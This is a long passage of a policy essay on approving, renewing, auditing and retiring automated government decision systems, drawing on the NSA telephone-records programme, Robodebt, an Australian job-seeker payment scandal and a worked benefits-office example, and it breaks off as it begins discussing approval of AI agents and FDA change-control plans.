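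The review did not end the violations. On 23 September the NSA told the court that analysts had sent search results to colleagues without the training that the new order required. Walton was "deeply troubled", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Application of the Federal Bureau of Investigation for an Order*. The Clearinghouse also says that in November he found the agency's reports on another kind of search too thin and demanded more detail. But the court heard about the September violations within three weeks of the order, compared with 31 months for the alert list.

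### Inspecting the system instead of the last report

Renewing an approval based on old paperwork repeats the original mistake. The NSA's renewals were already far more frequent than any benefits office would attempt, and shortening the time between them would probably have produced only more copies of the same paragraph.

A judge who had asked for the evidence behind just two numbers picked at random from the alert list in January 2009 would almost certainly have discovered the problem. The chance that both met the standard was about 1% (0.11 × 0.11).

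The sample of phone numbers would have had to come from the running system, though. The reports gave the size of the alert list as 3,980 in August 2006 and 27,090 in November 2008, but both figures came from a different file, the NSA's record of which numbers it had approved. Anyone who sampled the approved numbers in that file would have found a suspicion decision behind nearly every one and missed the fault.

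The expiry date gave the court power but no information. When Walton made his March order, the existing approval had four days left. The government needed a new one, so he could attach conditions to it. If the 2006 approval had been permanent, a judge would have had to find grounds to reopen it.

Expiry also makes it easier to end something that has stopped being useful. The NSA once ran a similar programme for internet records, and when it concluded that the programme had limited value, it did not apply for another renewal. Walton pressed the government on whether the telephone records programme was useful. The government had cited three preliminary investigations that the FBI opened on tips from the programme, and he replied that opening an investigation was not very significant in itself. In August the government cited 27 full investigations. Each renewal should require such evidence,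 because a system can meet all its conditions and still achieve nothing.

By 2013 the renewals rested on newer evidence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *BR 13-109 Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013) lists a summary of a meeting where officials assessed compliance, and reports every 30 days that also covered the automated searches. But the court had been renewing the approval for seven years before it first explained, in this August 2013 opinion, why the law permitted the programme. PCLOB concluded in 2014 that the statute did not authorise it. Inspecting the software would not have settled that legal question, so somebody also has to reread the law at each renewal.

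The NSA is an extreme case because the court overseeing it heard only one side, and the people in the records did not know that anyone was searching them. Recipients at the benefits office, however, get letters and can object. They will report wrong demands, but they can't report that a forgotten module is still running.

### Renewing on a date or after an event

An approver can also require a new decision after certain events, as Finnish law does when a change affects the conditions for deployment. The most useful events are those that undermine something the original approver relied on:

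| Event | Example | What to examine again |
|---|---|---|
| The law changes | A court order starts to govern the NSA's telephone records, but the alert list stays in use | Every rule and module that depends on the old law |
| A data source changes | A telephone company changes its software and starts sending the NSA customers' credit card numbers | What now arrives, and who can see it |
| The supplier changes | The benefits office replaces its own program with a commercial one | All test cases, and who can alter the settings |
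| The use changes | The office adds people who have two employers | The scope and the evidence behind each threshold |
| Errors reach a set level | 30% of the appeals decided in a month succeed | Whether the system should continue |

Such triggers work faster than a fixed review date, but somebody has to notice the event. The telephone company did not tell the NSA about its new software. Six months after discovering the card numbers, the agency was still receiving a significant number of them, despite several attempts to stop it. It asked the companies for advance notice of future changes of this kind. The benefits office should include a duty to give such notice in its agreement with the tax authority before anything goes wrong.

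A person who notices an event that would require a new approval may prefer not to classify it that way, especially if the approval would take three months. In 2022, Australian officials considered an amended statute and decided that the amendment changed nothing.

Small changes can also add up to a large one without a full review. If a manager at the benefits office proposes to lower the tolerance from 12% to 11%, the effect may look too small for a full review, and so will a later step from 11% to 10%. The office should therefore compare each proposal with the value in the last full approval, not with last month's setting. Some changes can be approved in advance within stated bounds, as American regulators allow for certain medical devices.

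An approval should set a date for review and also name events that trigger one, because a scheduled review catches slow changes and events that everybody missed. A current American rule on security logs does both. According to ExecutiveGov, the reference design is reassessed every year, and agencies must also update their work whenever the government's cybersecurity agency revises that design.

### Security authorisations and bank models

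American agencies have decades of experience with approvals that expire. Before a federal computer system goes into operation, a senior official has to authorise it by accepting its security risks in writing. The Office of Management and Budget used to require a new authorisation at least every three years. Since 2016 its policy has favoured "ongoing authorisation", in which the official receives results from continuous monitoring and may have to decide again on a set date or after a particular event.

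The three-year cycle had a predictable weakness, which was that an office could extend every expired approval with one memo, so the expiry dates had little force. In November 2014, the inspector general of the government's personnel office reported that 11 of its major systems were running without a valid authorisation and recommended that the office consider shutting them down. In April 2015 the office instead extended every authorisation that had already expired, along with those due to expire by September 2016. It discovered a serious break-in to its networks the same month, though new signatures would not have kept the hackers out.

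Recent American policy places more emphasis on individual responsibility and results. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) makes each agency head ultimately responsible for the security of software allowed to run on the agency's network. The consultancy Guidehouse reports that OMB's March 2026 revision of its internal control rules asks agencies to show that their controls achieve the intended outcomes, with less emphasis on the number of procedures. According to Mondaq's *OMB Issues New Policy on Federal IT Transparency and Acquisition Oversight*, chief information officers must advise whether to continue, modify or terminate an IT programme. Officials will probably think harder when they have to choose among these three options than when they are only asked to sign.

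Banks do something closer to the NSA's full review. They use models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default. In guidance issued in 2011, American regulators told banks to have people who had not built a model check its reasoning, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. The regulators also told banks to review each model at least once a year to see whether it still worked as intended and whether the earlier checks were still sufficient.

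The regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve expects the new text to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets (*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The OCC, which regulates national banks, describes the approach as risk-based, so a bank should match its effort to its size, complexity and the risk of its models (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). The guidance still covers validation and monitoring, but a third regulator, the FDIC, states that it contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism" (quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026). The guidance also does not cover generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

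Flexible guidance suits a bank better than it would suit the benefits office, because a bank with a bad credit model loses its own money and so has a reason to look for the fault. If the benefits software demands too much money, the recipients bear the loss and the office's recovery figures improve. The office should therefore adopt the independent check used in banking but make it compulsory.

### When the number stays the same and its meaning changes

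Inflation can change an approval without any event at all. If prices rise by 4% a year for ten years, the benefits office's $500 recovery limit is worth much less in the money of the year when the secretary approved it:

$500 / 1.04¹⁰ = $338

Suppose the software could demand repayment of a $400 overpayment by itself in the first year. Ten years later, an overpayment with the same buying power would be $592, and a caseworker would have to decide it. The software handles fewer of the debts the secretary had in mind, and the caseworkers' queue grows although nobody has changed the rules.

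More human review means less time for each file unless the office hires more caseworkers. With other thresholds, inflation harms people directly. If a benefit is open only to people with savings below $5,000 and nobody raises that limit, the software will turn away people who are no richer than those it used to accept. In both cases the nightly comparison will show no problem, because the live setting still matches the register.

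The next secretary can go back to the recorded reason for the limit, which was that most recipients could repay $500 within three months. After ten years, that reason would support a limit of $740 if recipients' incomes have kept pace with prices, or less if benefits have fallen behind. If the approval were renewed every three years, inflation would reduce the limit's value by only about 11%, to $444, before somebody reviewed it.

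The secretary could instead approve a formula that raises the limit each year in line with prices. This saves work, but someone still has to supervise the formula. American agencies normally adjust their civil penalties for inflation each year, but a White House list of memoranda includes one from April 2026 that cancelled that year's adjustment. An agency whose software applied the increase automatically would have charged too much unless somebody switched it off.

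### A renewal at the benefits office

The approval ends on 28 February 2027, so work on the renewal should start about six months earlier. Someone who did not write the original approval or any earlier renewal report should lead that work.

1. Ask the programmers to show every component that reads income data, calculates a debt or sends a letter. Compare the result with the register. Anything missing from the register needs an explanation, however small it is.
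2. Take counts from the running software for each approved limit, such as the number of automatic demands above $500 or to people with two employers.
3. Check a random sample of live decisions against the Act and the approval. The monthly checks already cover 600 decisions a year, so the office may need few extra files.
4. Go through the reasons in the register one at a time. Draw a new sample for the 12% tolerance, recalculate the $500 limit and have a lawyer reread the statute.
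5. Write a description of what the system does from these results alone. Only then open the previous description, and account for every difference between the two.
6. Give the secretary four choices: to renew the approval, change it, renew it for a shorter period or end it.

Step 5 takes perhaps two more days than updating the old document. It would have helped the NSA more than any other step, because a lawyer describing the alert list without the August 2006 text would have had to ask an engineer how it worked.

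The approval should also state what happens if nobody signs in time. For this system, the demands should stop on 1 March and the debts should be put on hold. If a system pays benefits, the payments should continue, as they would in an emergency stop. The secretary might allow one extension of 60 days, with written reasons, because the inspection could find a fault that takes time to understand. Allowing more extensions would let the office put off the inspection indefinitely.

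### Retiring a system and its approval

Either a system or its approval can outlast the other. After 2015 the NSA collected telephone records under a new law, with narrower requests to the phone companies. FCW's *'Technical irregularities' plagued contact chaining at NSA* (2019) reports that the NSA still received more than 434 million records in 2018, some of them duplicates, by targeting 11 people or groups. Because of errors in the companies' data, it kept receiving records it had no right to hold. PCLOB counts about a dozen notices to the court from 2016 onwards, before the programme was suspended in early 2019. The NSA then deleted all the records and, according to Klein's *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein*, took the collection equipment out of service. PCLOB puts the programme's cost at more than $100 million over three years.

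The legal authority continued without a working system. It was due to expire in December 2019, but Congress extended it by three months in a spending measure, and the administration asked to make it permanent. Keeping the power would let the agency resume the collection if it solved the technical problems, but it would also let a later official restart it under an approval that nobody had reconsidered in light of the errors. To try again, the NSA could instead have asked for a new approval and explained what had changed.

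Stopping a system completely is hard because parts of it may run elsewhere. In 2006 the NSA told the court that it had stopped adding certain American numbers to the alert list without a lawyer's review. It had, but staff kept adding such numbers, unreviewed, to the agency's record of approved numbers until December 2008. When the NSA mistakenly loaded that record into the alert list a month later, 46 of the unreviewed numbers set off alerts. Years later, technicians found nearly 3,000 files of telephone records on a server the agency had used to move data to a new system. The agency should have destroyed those records after five years.

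If the benefits office retires its income-matching software, it should end the approval in stages. The power to send new demands can end on the first day. A person who received a letter the day before still has 28 days to reply, so the part of the software that suspends recovery after a reply has to keep working for at least that long. Some recipients will be paying in instalments and others will have appeals under way, so somebody needs authority over those cases until the last one closes.

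Meanwhile, the programmers should cancel the software's access to the tax authority's data, remove its scheduled jobs and search for copies on test and backup machines. They should then enter a made-up case that would previously have produced a demand, and check that nothing is printed. Other offices may have been using the results without telling anyone, so the director should announce the closing date well in advance and ask who depends on the results.

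The office can delete income data it no longer needs, but it must keep enough information to explain past decisions. This includes the final version of the business rules, the history of settings and the records behind any decision that people can still challenge. The register entry should also stay, with the date the approval ended and the reason. Approval 2024-07 will no longer cover the software, so a future director who wants to switch it back on will have to ask the secretary for a new approval.

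## Auditing the system, assigning responsibility and repairing the harm

The benefits office in our example keeps records of its old rules and settings so that an outsider, normally an auditor from another public body, can later work out why it sent a particular demand for payment. The auditor, not the office, should choose which decision to examine. If that decision was wrong, the same records help establish who should be held responsible and who else is owed a refund.

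### Reconstructing one decision

Suppose the auditor picks a demand for $430 that the office sent on 14 April 2025. The recipient had reported $20,000 and her employer $23,000. The auditor needs five things as they stood on that day:

- the text of the Benefits Act, including its definition of income
- approval no. 2024-07, without the amendment that took effect in June
- the parameter values, which were a 10% tolerance and a $500 recovery limit
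- version 1.0 of the business rules and the code that carried them out
- the two income figures the software received

She runs the old code on the old figures. If the result is $430, the records are probably complete. She also works out the debt by hand from the Act, because a rerun repeats any mistake in the code's rules.

The income figures are the easiest of the five to lose, since many databases store only the latest value. If the employer corrected its figure to $21,500 in July and the office overwrote the old number, the auditor would see a gap of 7.5% and conclude that the software failed to apply its tolerance, when it had correctly processed the figures it had at the time. The office should refund the recipient anyway, because it would not have sent a demand if it had used the correct figures.

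If something is missing, the right conclusion depends on what it is:

| Missing | What the auditor can still do | What she should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the law | Look up the version in force that day | Nothing about the demand itself, but staff may not have known which version they were applying |
| Approval | Check the arithmetic | The office cannot show that anyone permitted the decision; a lawyer must decide whether the statute required written permission |
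| Parameter value | Infer it from other decisions | She knows roughly what value was in use, but not who chose it |
| Code version | Run a later version and compare it with results from the same week | She has only an estimate of what the old code did |
| Income figures | Ask the employer or the tax authority for a copy | If no copy exists, the office cannot prove the debt and should refund it |

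She can infer the tolerance from the other decisions made that week. If the smallest gap that led to a demand was 10.1% and the largest that did not was 9.9%, the tolerance was almost certainly 10%.

Under the last row of the table, some people will keep money they owed. But the office decided how long to store its data, and it cannot reasonably expect recipients to keep their payslips longer than that.

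Decisions that the auditor cannot reconstruct need their own category, like the one Deloitte used for the 31 Australian business rules for which it found no evidence either way. If an auditor checks 500 decisions, finds 10 wrong and cannot reconstruct another 40, the error rate in the sample is between 2% and 10%, but an agency that leaves out the 40 will report 2.2%.

### What national auditors have found

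*Automated Decision-Making in Public Administration* (2020), a report by Sweden's national audit office, examined the automated processing of parental benefit, individual income tax and learner drivers' permits. Automation had made the decisions faster and more uniform. But the agencies did too little to identify applications with a high risk of error, or to check afterwards whether the automated decisions were correct. They therefore had much better evidence of the savings from automation than of the accuracy of the decisions.

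The Netherlands Court of Audit examined individual systems in more detail in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It tested each one against a fixed list of basic requirements on governance, the model and its data, privacy and IT security. Six of the nine did not meet them all. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in the system they used to predict where crime would occur. The government also could not establish for itself whether a supplier's algorithm properly assessed the quality of passport photographs.

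The court chose the nine algorithms, so the share that failed, two thirds, may not hold for all Dutch government algorithms. The result also does not show how many people received a wrong decision. A system can fail because too many employees have passwords, even if it decides every case correctly. A system that passes may also be applying a bad rule. The court's 2024 survey of AI covered far more systems in less depth, and found that organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of them.

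The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) has begun an audit of Services Australia, which pays benefits under the name Centrelink. The audit, *Management of Centrelink automated decision-making*, is examining whether the agency has effective oversight and risk management, whether it is implementing automation effectively in selected initiatives, and whether the automation is transparent and subject to suitable quality checks. The auditors were collecting evidence in 2026 and invited public contributions until 26 July.

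None of the three questions mentions reconstructing past decisions, though the last could include it. Reconstruction would be worth trying at Services Australia, where an audit of how the agency protects its clients' privacy found deficiencies in both data matching and record-keeping (ANAO 2025).

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Investigators have reconstructed the approval of Robodebt more thoroughly than that of any other system. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and, according to SBS, recovered more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people.

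Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the income data from the tax office covered a whole year. Robodebt spread the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. For example, a man earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. His yearly income is $13,000, so the average is $500 a fortnight, and the software counts $500 as unreported income in each of his 13 fortnights on benefits. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $150, his false debt is $175 a fortnight, or $2,275 in total.

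Officials had used income averaging for more than 30 years, but only as a last resort, after a compliance officer had asked the employer and the recipient for details. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, found few signs of complaints about the old practice. Robodebt dropped the officer's enquiries and applied the average to anyone who did not reply or could not produce evidence from as far back as 2010.

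The reason was that the Department of Human Services, which then ran the payments, had enough staff to review only about 30,000 of the roughly 260,000 mismatches it received each year. By late 2014 it had identified 866,857 unreviewed mismatches, and it estimated that reviewing them would bring in A$1.2 billion.

### The legal advice and what ministers were told

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy and law. On 7 November 2014 its policy staff advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, and that they could not see how anyone would defend a debt calculated this way before a tribunal. On 18 December one of its lawyers confirmed the problem in a single cautious sentence, advising that an averaged debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

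The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found no evidence that Social Services passed on the November advice at the time, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Two Social Services officers told the NACC that they had thought the proposal laughable, or so bad that it made them want to swear, but they did not say so in their meetings with Human Services.

In January 2015, compliance staff at Human Services asked the department's own lawyers whether it could require people to respond online, and whether it could apply a result automatically when somebody failed to act. The lawyers answered those questions but did not mention whether averaging was lawful, because nobody had asked them. A month earlier, compliance staff had completed a checklist for the draft proposal, stating that the legal risk had been assessed and that no legislation was required. The NACC found no evidence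 that they had consulted a lawyer about it.

In one of the first ministerial briefs, in January, Human Services warned its minister, Marise Payne, that the scheme would need a change of policy and possibly of legislation. Scott Morrison, the Minister for Social Services, received another brief with a similar warning in February. On 20 February he authorised the two departments to develop the proposal.

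The NACC found that on 27 February Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, told Social Services officials that the revised proposal would not involve averaging. He deleted the reference to averaging from the document for Cabinet and added a statement that the scheme would not change how officials assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March, as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio.

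Social Services officials soon understood that the scheme did use averaging. By the day of the approval, at least two of them had accepted the argument that this was lawful because a computer was only doing what officers had previously done as a last resort. But the old practice was defensible because officers searched for better evidence before anyone used the average, and the argument leaves out that step.

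### An outside check that failed

By the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting heavy public criticism, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation and asked Social Services for its legal advice. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to. She left the 2014 legal advice out of the first response. A second response wrongly suggested that Human Services had since changed how it used averaging, so new legislation was no longer needed.

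In April 2017 the Ombudsman determined that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it continued for more than two years. He had asked the right question but depended on the department for the answer. An auditor in that position should also ask for the instructions given to the lawyers, which would have shown that the 2014 advice was about the scheme the government later built.

Court action ended the scheme. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation. In November the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the recipients, and the court declared her debt invalid. A class action settlement followed in 2020, and the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) summarises. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation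 to the refunds, or about A$280 each if shared equally among 400,000 people.

Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement in June 2021, called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission later published many more of the internal records. The class members used these records to seek more compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

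### The findings about individuals

*Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, published in July 2023, contains 57 recommendations. The commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. Separately, in September 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the Department of Human Services, was one of the 12.

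The NACC at first declined to investigate anyone. Its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest in making that decision, and a deputy commissioner began an investigation in April 2025. Her report, published on 11 March 2026, found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Under the act, this includes using an official position dishonestly and does not require a bribe. The report found that the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

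Nobody will be prosecuted as a result. The NACC can compel people to answer its questions, but the key admissions it obtained cannot be used in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence was too weak. Centrelink took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning in 2017. She called the outcome "grossly disappointing", according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026). The government promised to table the sealed chapter now that the investigations had ended (Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*).

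The two inquiries disagree most about Morrison. According to the Royal Commission, he read in February that the scheme needed new legislation, then in March took a proposal to Cabinet that said it did not. The Commission concluded that he should have asked about the change, since nobody had explained it, and that by failing to make this obvious inquiry he allowed Cabinet to be misled.

The deputy commissioner answered that departments often changed their views while developing a proposal, and that ministers treated the final version as both departments' signed assurance. The Cabinet committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks, and its members relied mainly on summaries from the Department of Finance. If Morrison had asked, he would probably have heard that Social Services now better understood how the scheme complied with the law.

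That last argument is the weakest. It shows that asking a question might have brought a reassuring answer, but requesting the legal advice itself should have turned up the sentence of 18 December. The NACC also concluded that competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the scheme in its existing form. It considers the most effective safeguard to be requiring a written legal opinion and attaching it to the Cabinet submission. A minister can insist on that document even without time to study the software.

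In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026), the former minister welcomed the NACC's findings as clearing him of misleading Cabinet and as showing that his evidence about a longstanding practice of averaging was not untrue. The NACC found that the practice existed, as a last resort after an investigation, but left open whether anyone had told him about it before the approval. Its task was to look for dishonesty and bad faith. It agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of serious maladministration, which is different from corruption.

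### Who should answer

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. He argued that always blaming the person at the top turns responsibility into a ritual, and that blaming the whole organisation gives nobody in it a reason to act differently. He would ask whether each official contributed to the result by act or omission, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

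Applied to Robodebt, this covers more people than the corruption findings do. Withnell misled his colleagues. The officers who thought the proposal laughable contributed by keeping quiet, and the compliance staff contributed by not asking their lawyers the question that mattered. Both groups may have been honest, but they could have acted differently.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias took a more radical view in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that if a machine keeps learning after its release, there may be nobody to blame for what it does. People can be held responsible only for what they can foresee and control, he reasoned, and the makers and operators of such a machine can do neither.

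This does not fit Robodebt, which averaged a person's annual income over 26 fortnights. Anybody who knew that casual workers have irregular incomes could predict the errors, and officials did predict them. Even with a learning system, the approver can foresee that its results will be hard to predict. She can refuse permission, restrict the system to harmless decisions or demand a way to reverse its results. If she does none of these, she has taken a risk with other people's money, and approving the system without knowing what it would do is part of what she did wrong.

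A secretary cannot read the code, and it would be unreasonable to blame her for every programming error. But she should be able to explain in her own words what the system does to a person, what evidence shows that it works, and why the law permits it. A secretary who could not explain why the system sent a demand for $430 was not in a position to approve it. A similar French rule requires an authority to master its algorithm well enough to explain a decision.

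When an automated system fails, blame also tends to fall on the nearest human, who often had little control over it, rather than on the technology or its designers. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compared the human operator to the part of a car built to absorb the force of a crash. The Australian aged care department came close to blaming people this way when it attributed bad funding results to assessors who had no power to correct them.

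A supplier should be responsible for a product that departs from its specification, or for hiding a defect, but not for the lawfulness of a rule that the public body told it to apply. If the body cannot check the product because the contract keeps the code secret, whoever signed the contract is partly responsible.

In the benefits office, responsibility could fall like this:

| What went wrong | Who answers first | What could change that |
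|---|---|---|
| The 10% tolerance was unreasonable from the start | The deputy secretary who approved it | She relied on sound written evidence that later proved misleading |
| Somebody changed the tolerance without approval | The person who made the change, and the director of debt operations | The director had a working control that the person deliberately evaded |
| The law changed and the software did not | The head of benefits policy | Programmers signed a wrong description of what the software did |
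| A caseworker confirmed a wrong debt | The manager who gave her 120 cases a day | She had the time, information and power to correct it |
| A supplier's update altered the results | The supplier, and the official who accepted the update | The supplier hid the change from a competent test |

The office owes the recipient a refund in every row of the table, and it should pay without waiting to settle who is to blame. For Robodebt, that question was not settled until 11 years after the approval.

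### Proposals from 2026

Some recent writing on administrative law and AI addresses how to keep responsibility traceable from the start. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares modern officials to Chinese emperors who kept the final say while their ministers chose which papers reached them and drafted the replies. AI systems that search records and write recommendations could put officials in the same position. The official would still sign, but whoever controls the draft would make most of the decision. Robodebt shows that human drafters can take over a decision in this way without any AI.

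Niu also compares countries between 2016 and 2024 and finds that those with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. This could mean that these governments deal with failures internally, out of public view, or that they make fewer mistakes.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes three changes to American law. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. An update that in effect amended the rule the system applies would require a new procedure. Courts would base their deference on whether an agency had audited its systems against set standards, instead of on its expertise.

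For systems that change often, the dossier would give an auditor one of her five items, the version. Deferring to audits is attractive because an agency can reuse one audit across many decisions, but it makes the court depend on the audit's quality. A court that had deferred to the Ombudsman's conclusion in 2017 would have upheld Robodebt. Courts should defer to an audit on accuracy, which judges are badly placed to measure, but not on whether the underlying rule is lawful.

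*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) treats public acceptance as a separate aim from accuracy. People are more likely to accept automated power if they can see who made the rules, understand the reasons and get an impartial review. Abiri wants that review to lead to remedies that correct the rule as well as the individual outcome. If the benefits office refunds everyone who appeals but leaves the faulty rule in place, it will keep making the same mistake with everyone who does not appeal.

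### Stopping the harm and finding everyone

To repair the harm, the office should first switch off the faulty function and then find the people it affected. Because complaints will identify only some of them, the office should search its records for every decision the fault could have affected, including those about closed cases and debts already repaid.

Australia's employment department (DEWR) and Services Australia had to repair the harm to the 964 job seekers whose payments they had unlawfully cancelled. The Commonwealth Ombudsman counted 985 cancellations in its second report on the matter, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025), since some people lost their payments more than once.

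DEWR stopped these cancellations on 4 July 2024 but did not announce this publicly until 26 February 2025, and did not begin contacting the people affected until 5 June. Some had by then waited three years. Services Australia was still sending letters that threatened cancellation in February 2025, seven months after the pause. An order to stop therefore has to cover the standard letters and staff guidance as well as the software.

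The Ombudsman also found that First Nations people made up 46% of those who had lost their payments, compared with an average of 16% of the people using the employment service. In another count, 24% of those affected had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. The first comparison does not prove that the software treated First Nations people differently, because the figures do not show how many were already in the Penalty Zone, where cancellation was possible. But it should have influenced the design of the remedy, because people in these circumstances would struggle to gather documents from three years ago.

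### Case by case or all at once

DEWR decided to compensate only those who would have kept their payments if an officer had properly considered their circumstances. Its staff reviewed each file and, if it showed a loss, recommended compensation of at least the income support the person had missed. Otherwise, the person could send in more information. Anybody with further losses, such as loan interest or late-payment penalties, had to claim for them separately.

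By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended A$936,125 in compensation across 651 cases, an average of about A$1,440. Services Australia had paid 604 people. Of the roughly 310 people for whom DEWR recommended no compensation, 54 had sent in more information.

DEWR argued that the government's scheme for compensating people for defective administration requires it to consider each person's actual loss. This makes some sense, because a person whose payment an officer would have lawfully cancelled anyway is no worse off financially.

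The Ombudsman found the approach neither fair nor reasonable. The agencies had made the error and then waited, leaving job seekers to correct it. A cancellation that might have been lawful under a proper process was still unlawful, and the person still went without money for food or rent.

The files were also poor evidence for answering DEWR's question. The report found that the companies supervising job seekers often recorded little about the job seekers' circumstances. Between July and September 2024, 61% of Services Australia's findings that somebody was not capable of meeting their requirements rested on newly disclosed information. An officer who had spoken to the person in 2022 might have learned of an illness or a family crisis that the file does not mention. Because nobody asked about such things, a reviewer who reads only the file in 2025 will sometimes conclude that the cancellation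 would have gone ahead.

Paying the remaining 310 or so people the average amount would have cost only about A$450,000, close to the A$440,000 that DEWR agreed to pay Deloitte to review the system. Some of the money would have gone to people who had suffered no loss, but DEWR could have paid everyone within weeks.

The government took that route with Robodebt when it cancelled all the debts based on averaging. Some of the people charged had probably been overpaid. But the government could not tell which ones without the fortnightly evidence it had never collected, and investigating several hundred thousand people again would have repeated much of the harm.

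Case-by-case review is better when the amounts are large, the cases are few and the records are good. It also suits errors that helped some people and hurt others, because reversing them in bulk would create new debts. When the records are thin or there are many cases, the agency should reverse all the decisions first. If it still believes that a particular person owes money, it can make a new decision and bear the burden of proof.

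The choice may soon affect many more people. The Ombudsman noted concerns about a second type of cancellation, under another section of the same act, and cited a Guardian analysis concluding that more than 300,000 people had their payments illegally cancelled. If each review took two hours, 300,000 reviews would occupy about 360 staff for a year.

### Compensation beyond the refund

A refund does not make up for the harm people suffer while they are without the money. Someone who lost A$1,440 may have borrowed at high interest or fallen behind on the rent. The Ombudsman recommended that DEWR consider the total effect of an error, including stress and other non-financial harm, and help people describe their losses before it decides on an amount. DEWR's first letter did not give the date of the cancellation or the reason for it. The letter announcing compensation left out the amount, which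 Services Australia sent separately, so recipients could not check it or judge whether to claim more.

The benefits office could handle its own errors with one letter and one payment. The letter would give the date of the wrong demand, explain the mistake in two or three sentences, and state the refund and how the office calculated it. The payment would include the refund, interest and a small fixed sum for the trouble, and people would not have to claim it. Anyone with larger losses could call a named team, which would already have the file and could accept a reasonable account where no receipt survives. Before sending the letters, the office should check the calculation by hand on a sample of cases, because an automated system will also produce the list of refunds.

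## Approving AI agents and learning systems in advance

The auditor of the benefits office could run the old rules on the old income figures and expect to get $430 again, because fixed rules give the same answer to the same input. She could not count on this with a trained AI model. Some models give different answers to the same input, and if a supplier runs the model on its own servers, last year's version may no longer be available.

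Suppose the office wants software to handle the replies to its demands, which now go to a caseworker. It considers an AI agent, which is AI that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. The agent would read the letter, look up the file, ask the employer for payslips, correct the income record, recalculate the debt and write back. One reply might take five actions and another 40.

### What the secretary can no longer read

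When the secretary approved a tolerance of 10%, she knew what would happen to a recipient with a gap of 9%. But nobody can tell how a large trained model will treat a particular letter by reading its settings, which are numbers produced by training.

Some trained systems are easier to inspect than others. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of the child protection score in Allegheny County, which comes from a formula that assigns a weight to each fact about a family, so an auditor can see which facts raise the score. Amazon's abandoned tool for screening job applicants, by contrast, learned from ten years of résumés to mark down applications that mentioned women's colleges or sports, and no single rule in it produced the bias. Officials have to test a system on many cases to find a fault like that.

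Public bodies that use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, usually get them from a supplier. The supplier can update the model while the approval, the register entry and the office's own code stay the same, so the nightly comparison of settings would not detect the change. The supplier's general test scores are also weak evidence of how well the model will do a particular job. New York City's chatbot for business owners ran on outside models and wrongly told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues attribute this to a lack of testing on the city's own subject matter.

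An agent also chooses steps that nobody listed. If a payslip is missing, it might write to the employer, search the recipient's earlier claims or ask her for a bank statement. The secretary can't approve each step in advance, because she doesn't know them all. She can only approve a class of actions, such as correcting an income record when a payslip supports the correction. This is more like delegating to a junior official than approving a rule, except that nobody can hold the agent responsible. An authority using such a system would find it hard to meet France's requirement that it master its algorithm.

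### How American regulators approve changes to medical AI

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Manufacturers generally need a new submission for significant changes, which is awkward for AI that they want to retrain regularly. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve an optional predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

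According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely effects. FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar about the previous edition of that text, explains what each part contains:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states whether the change happens automatically or by hand, and whether every device gets it or only those at certain sites.
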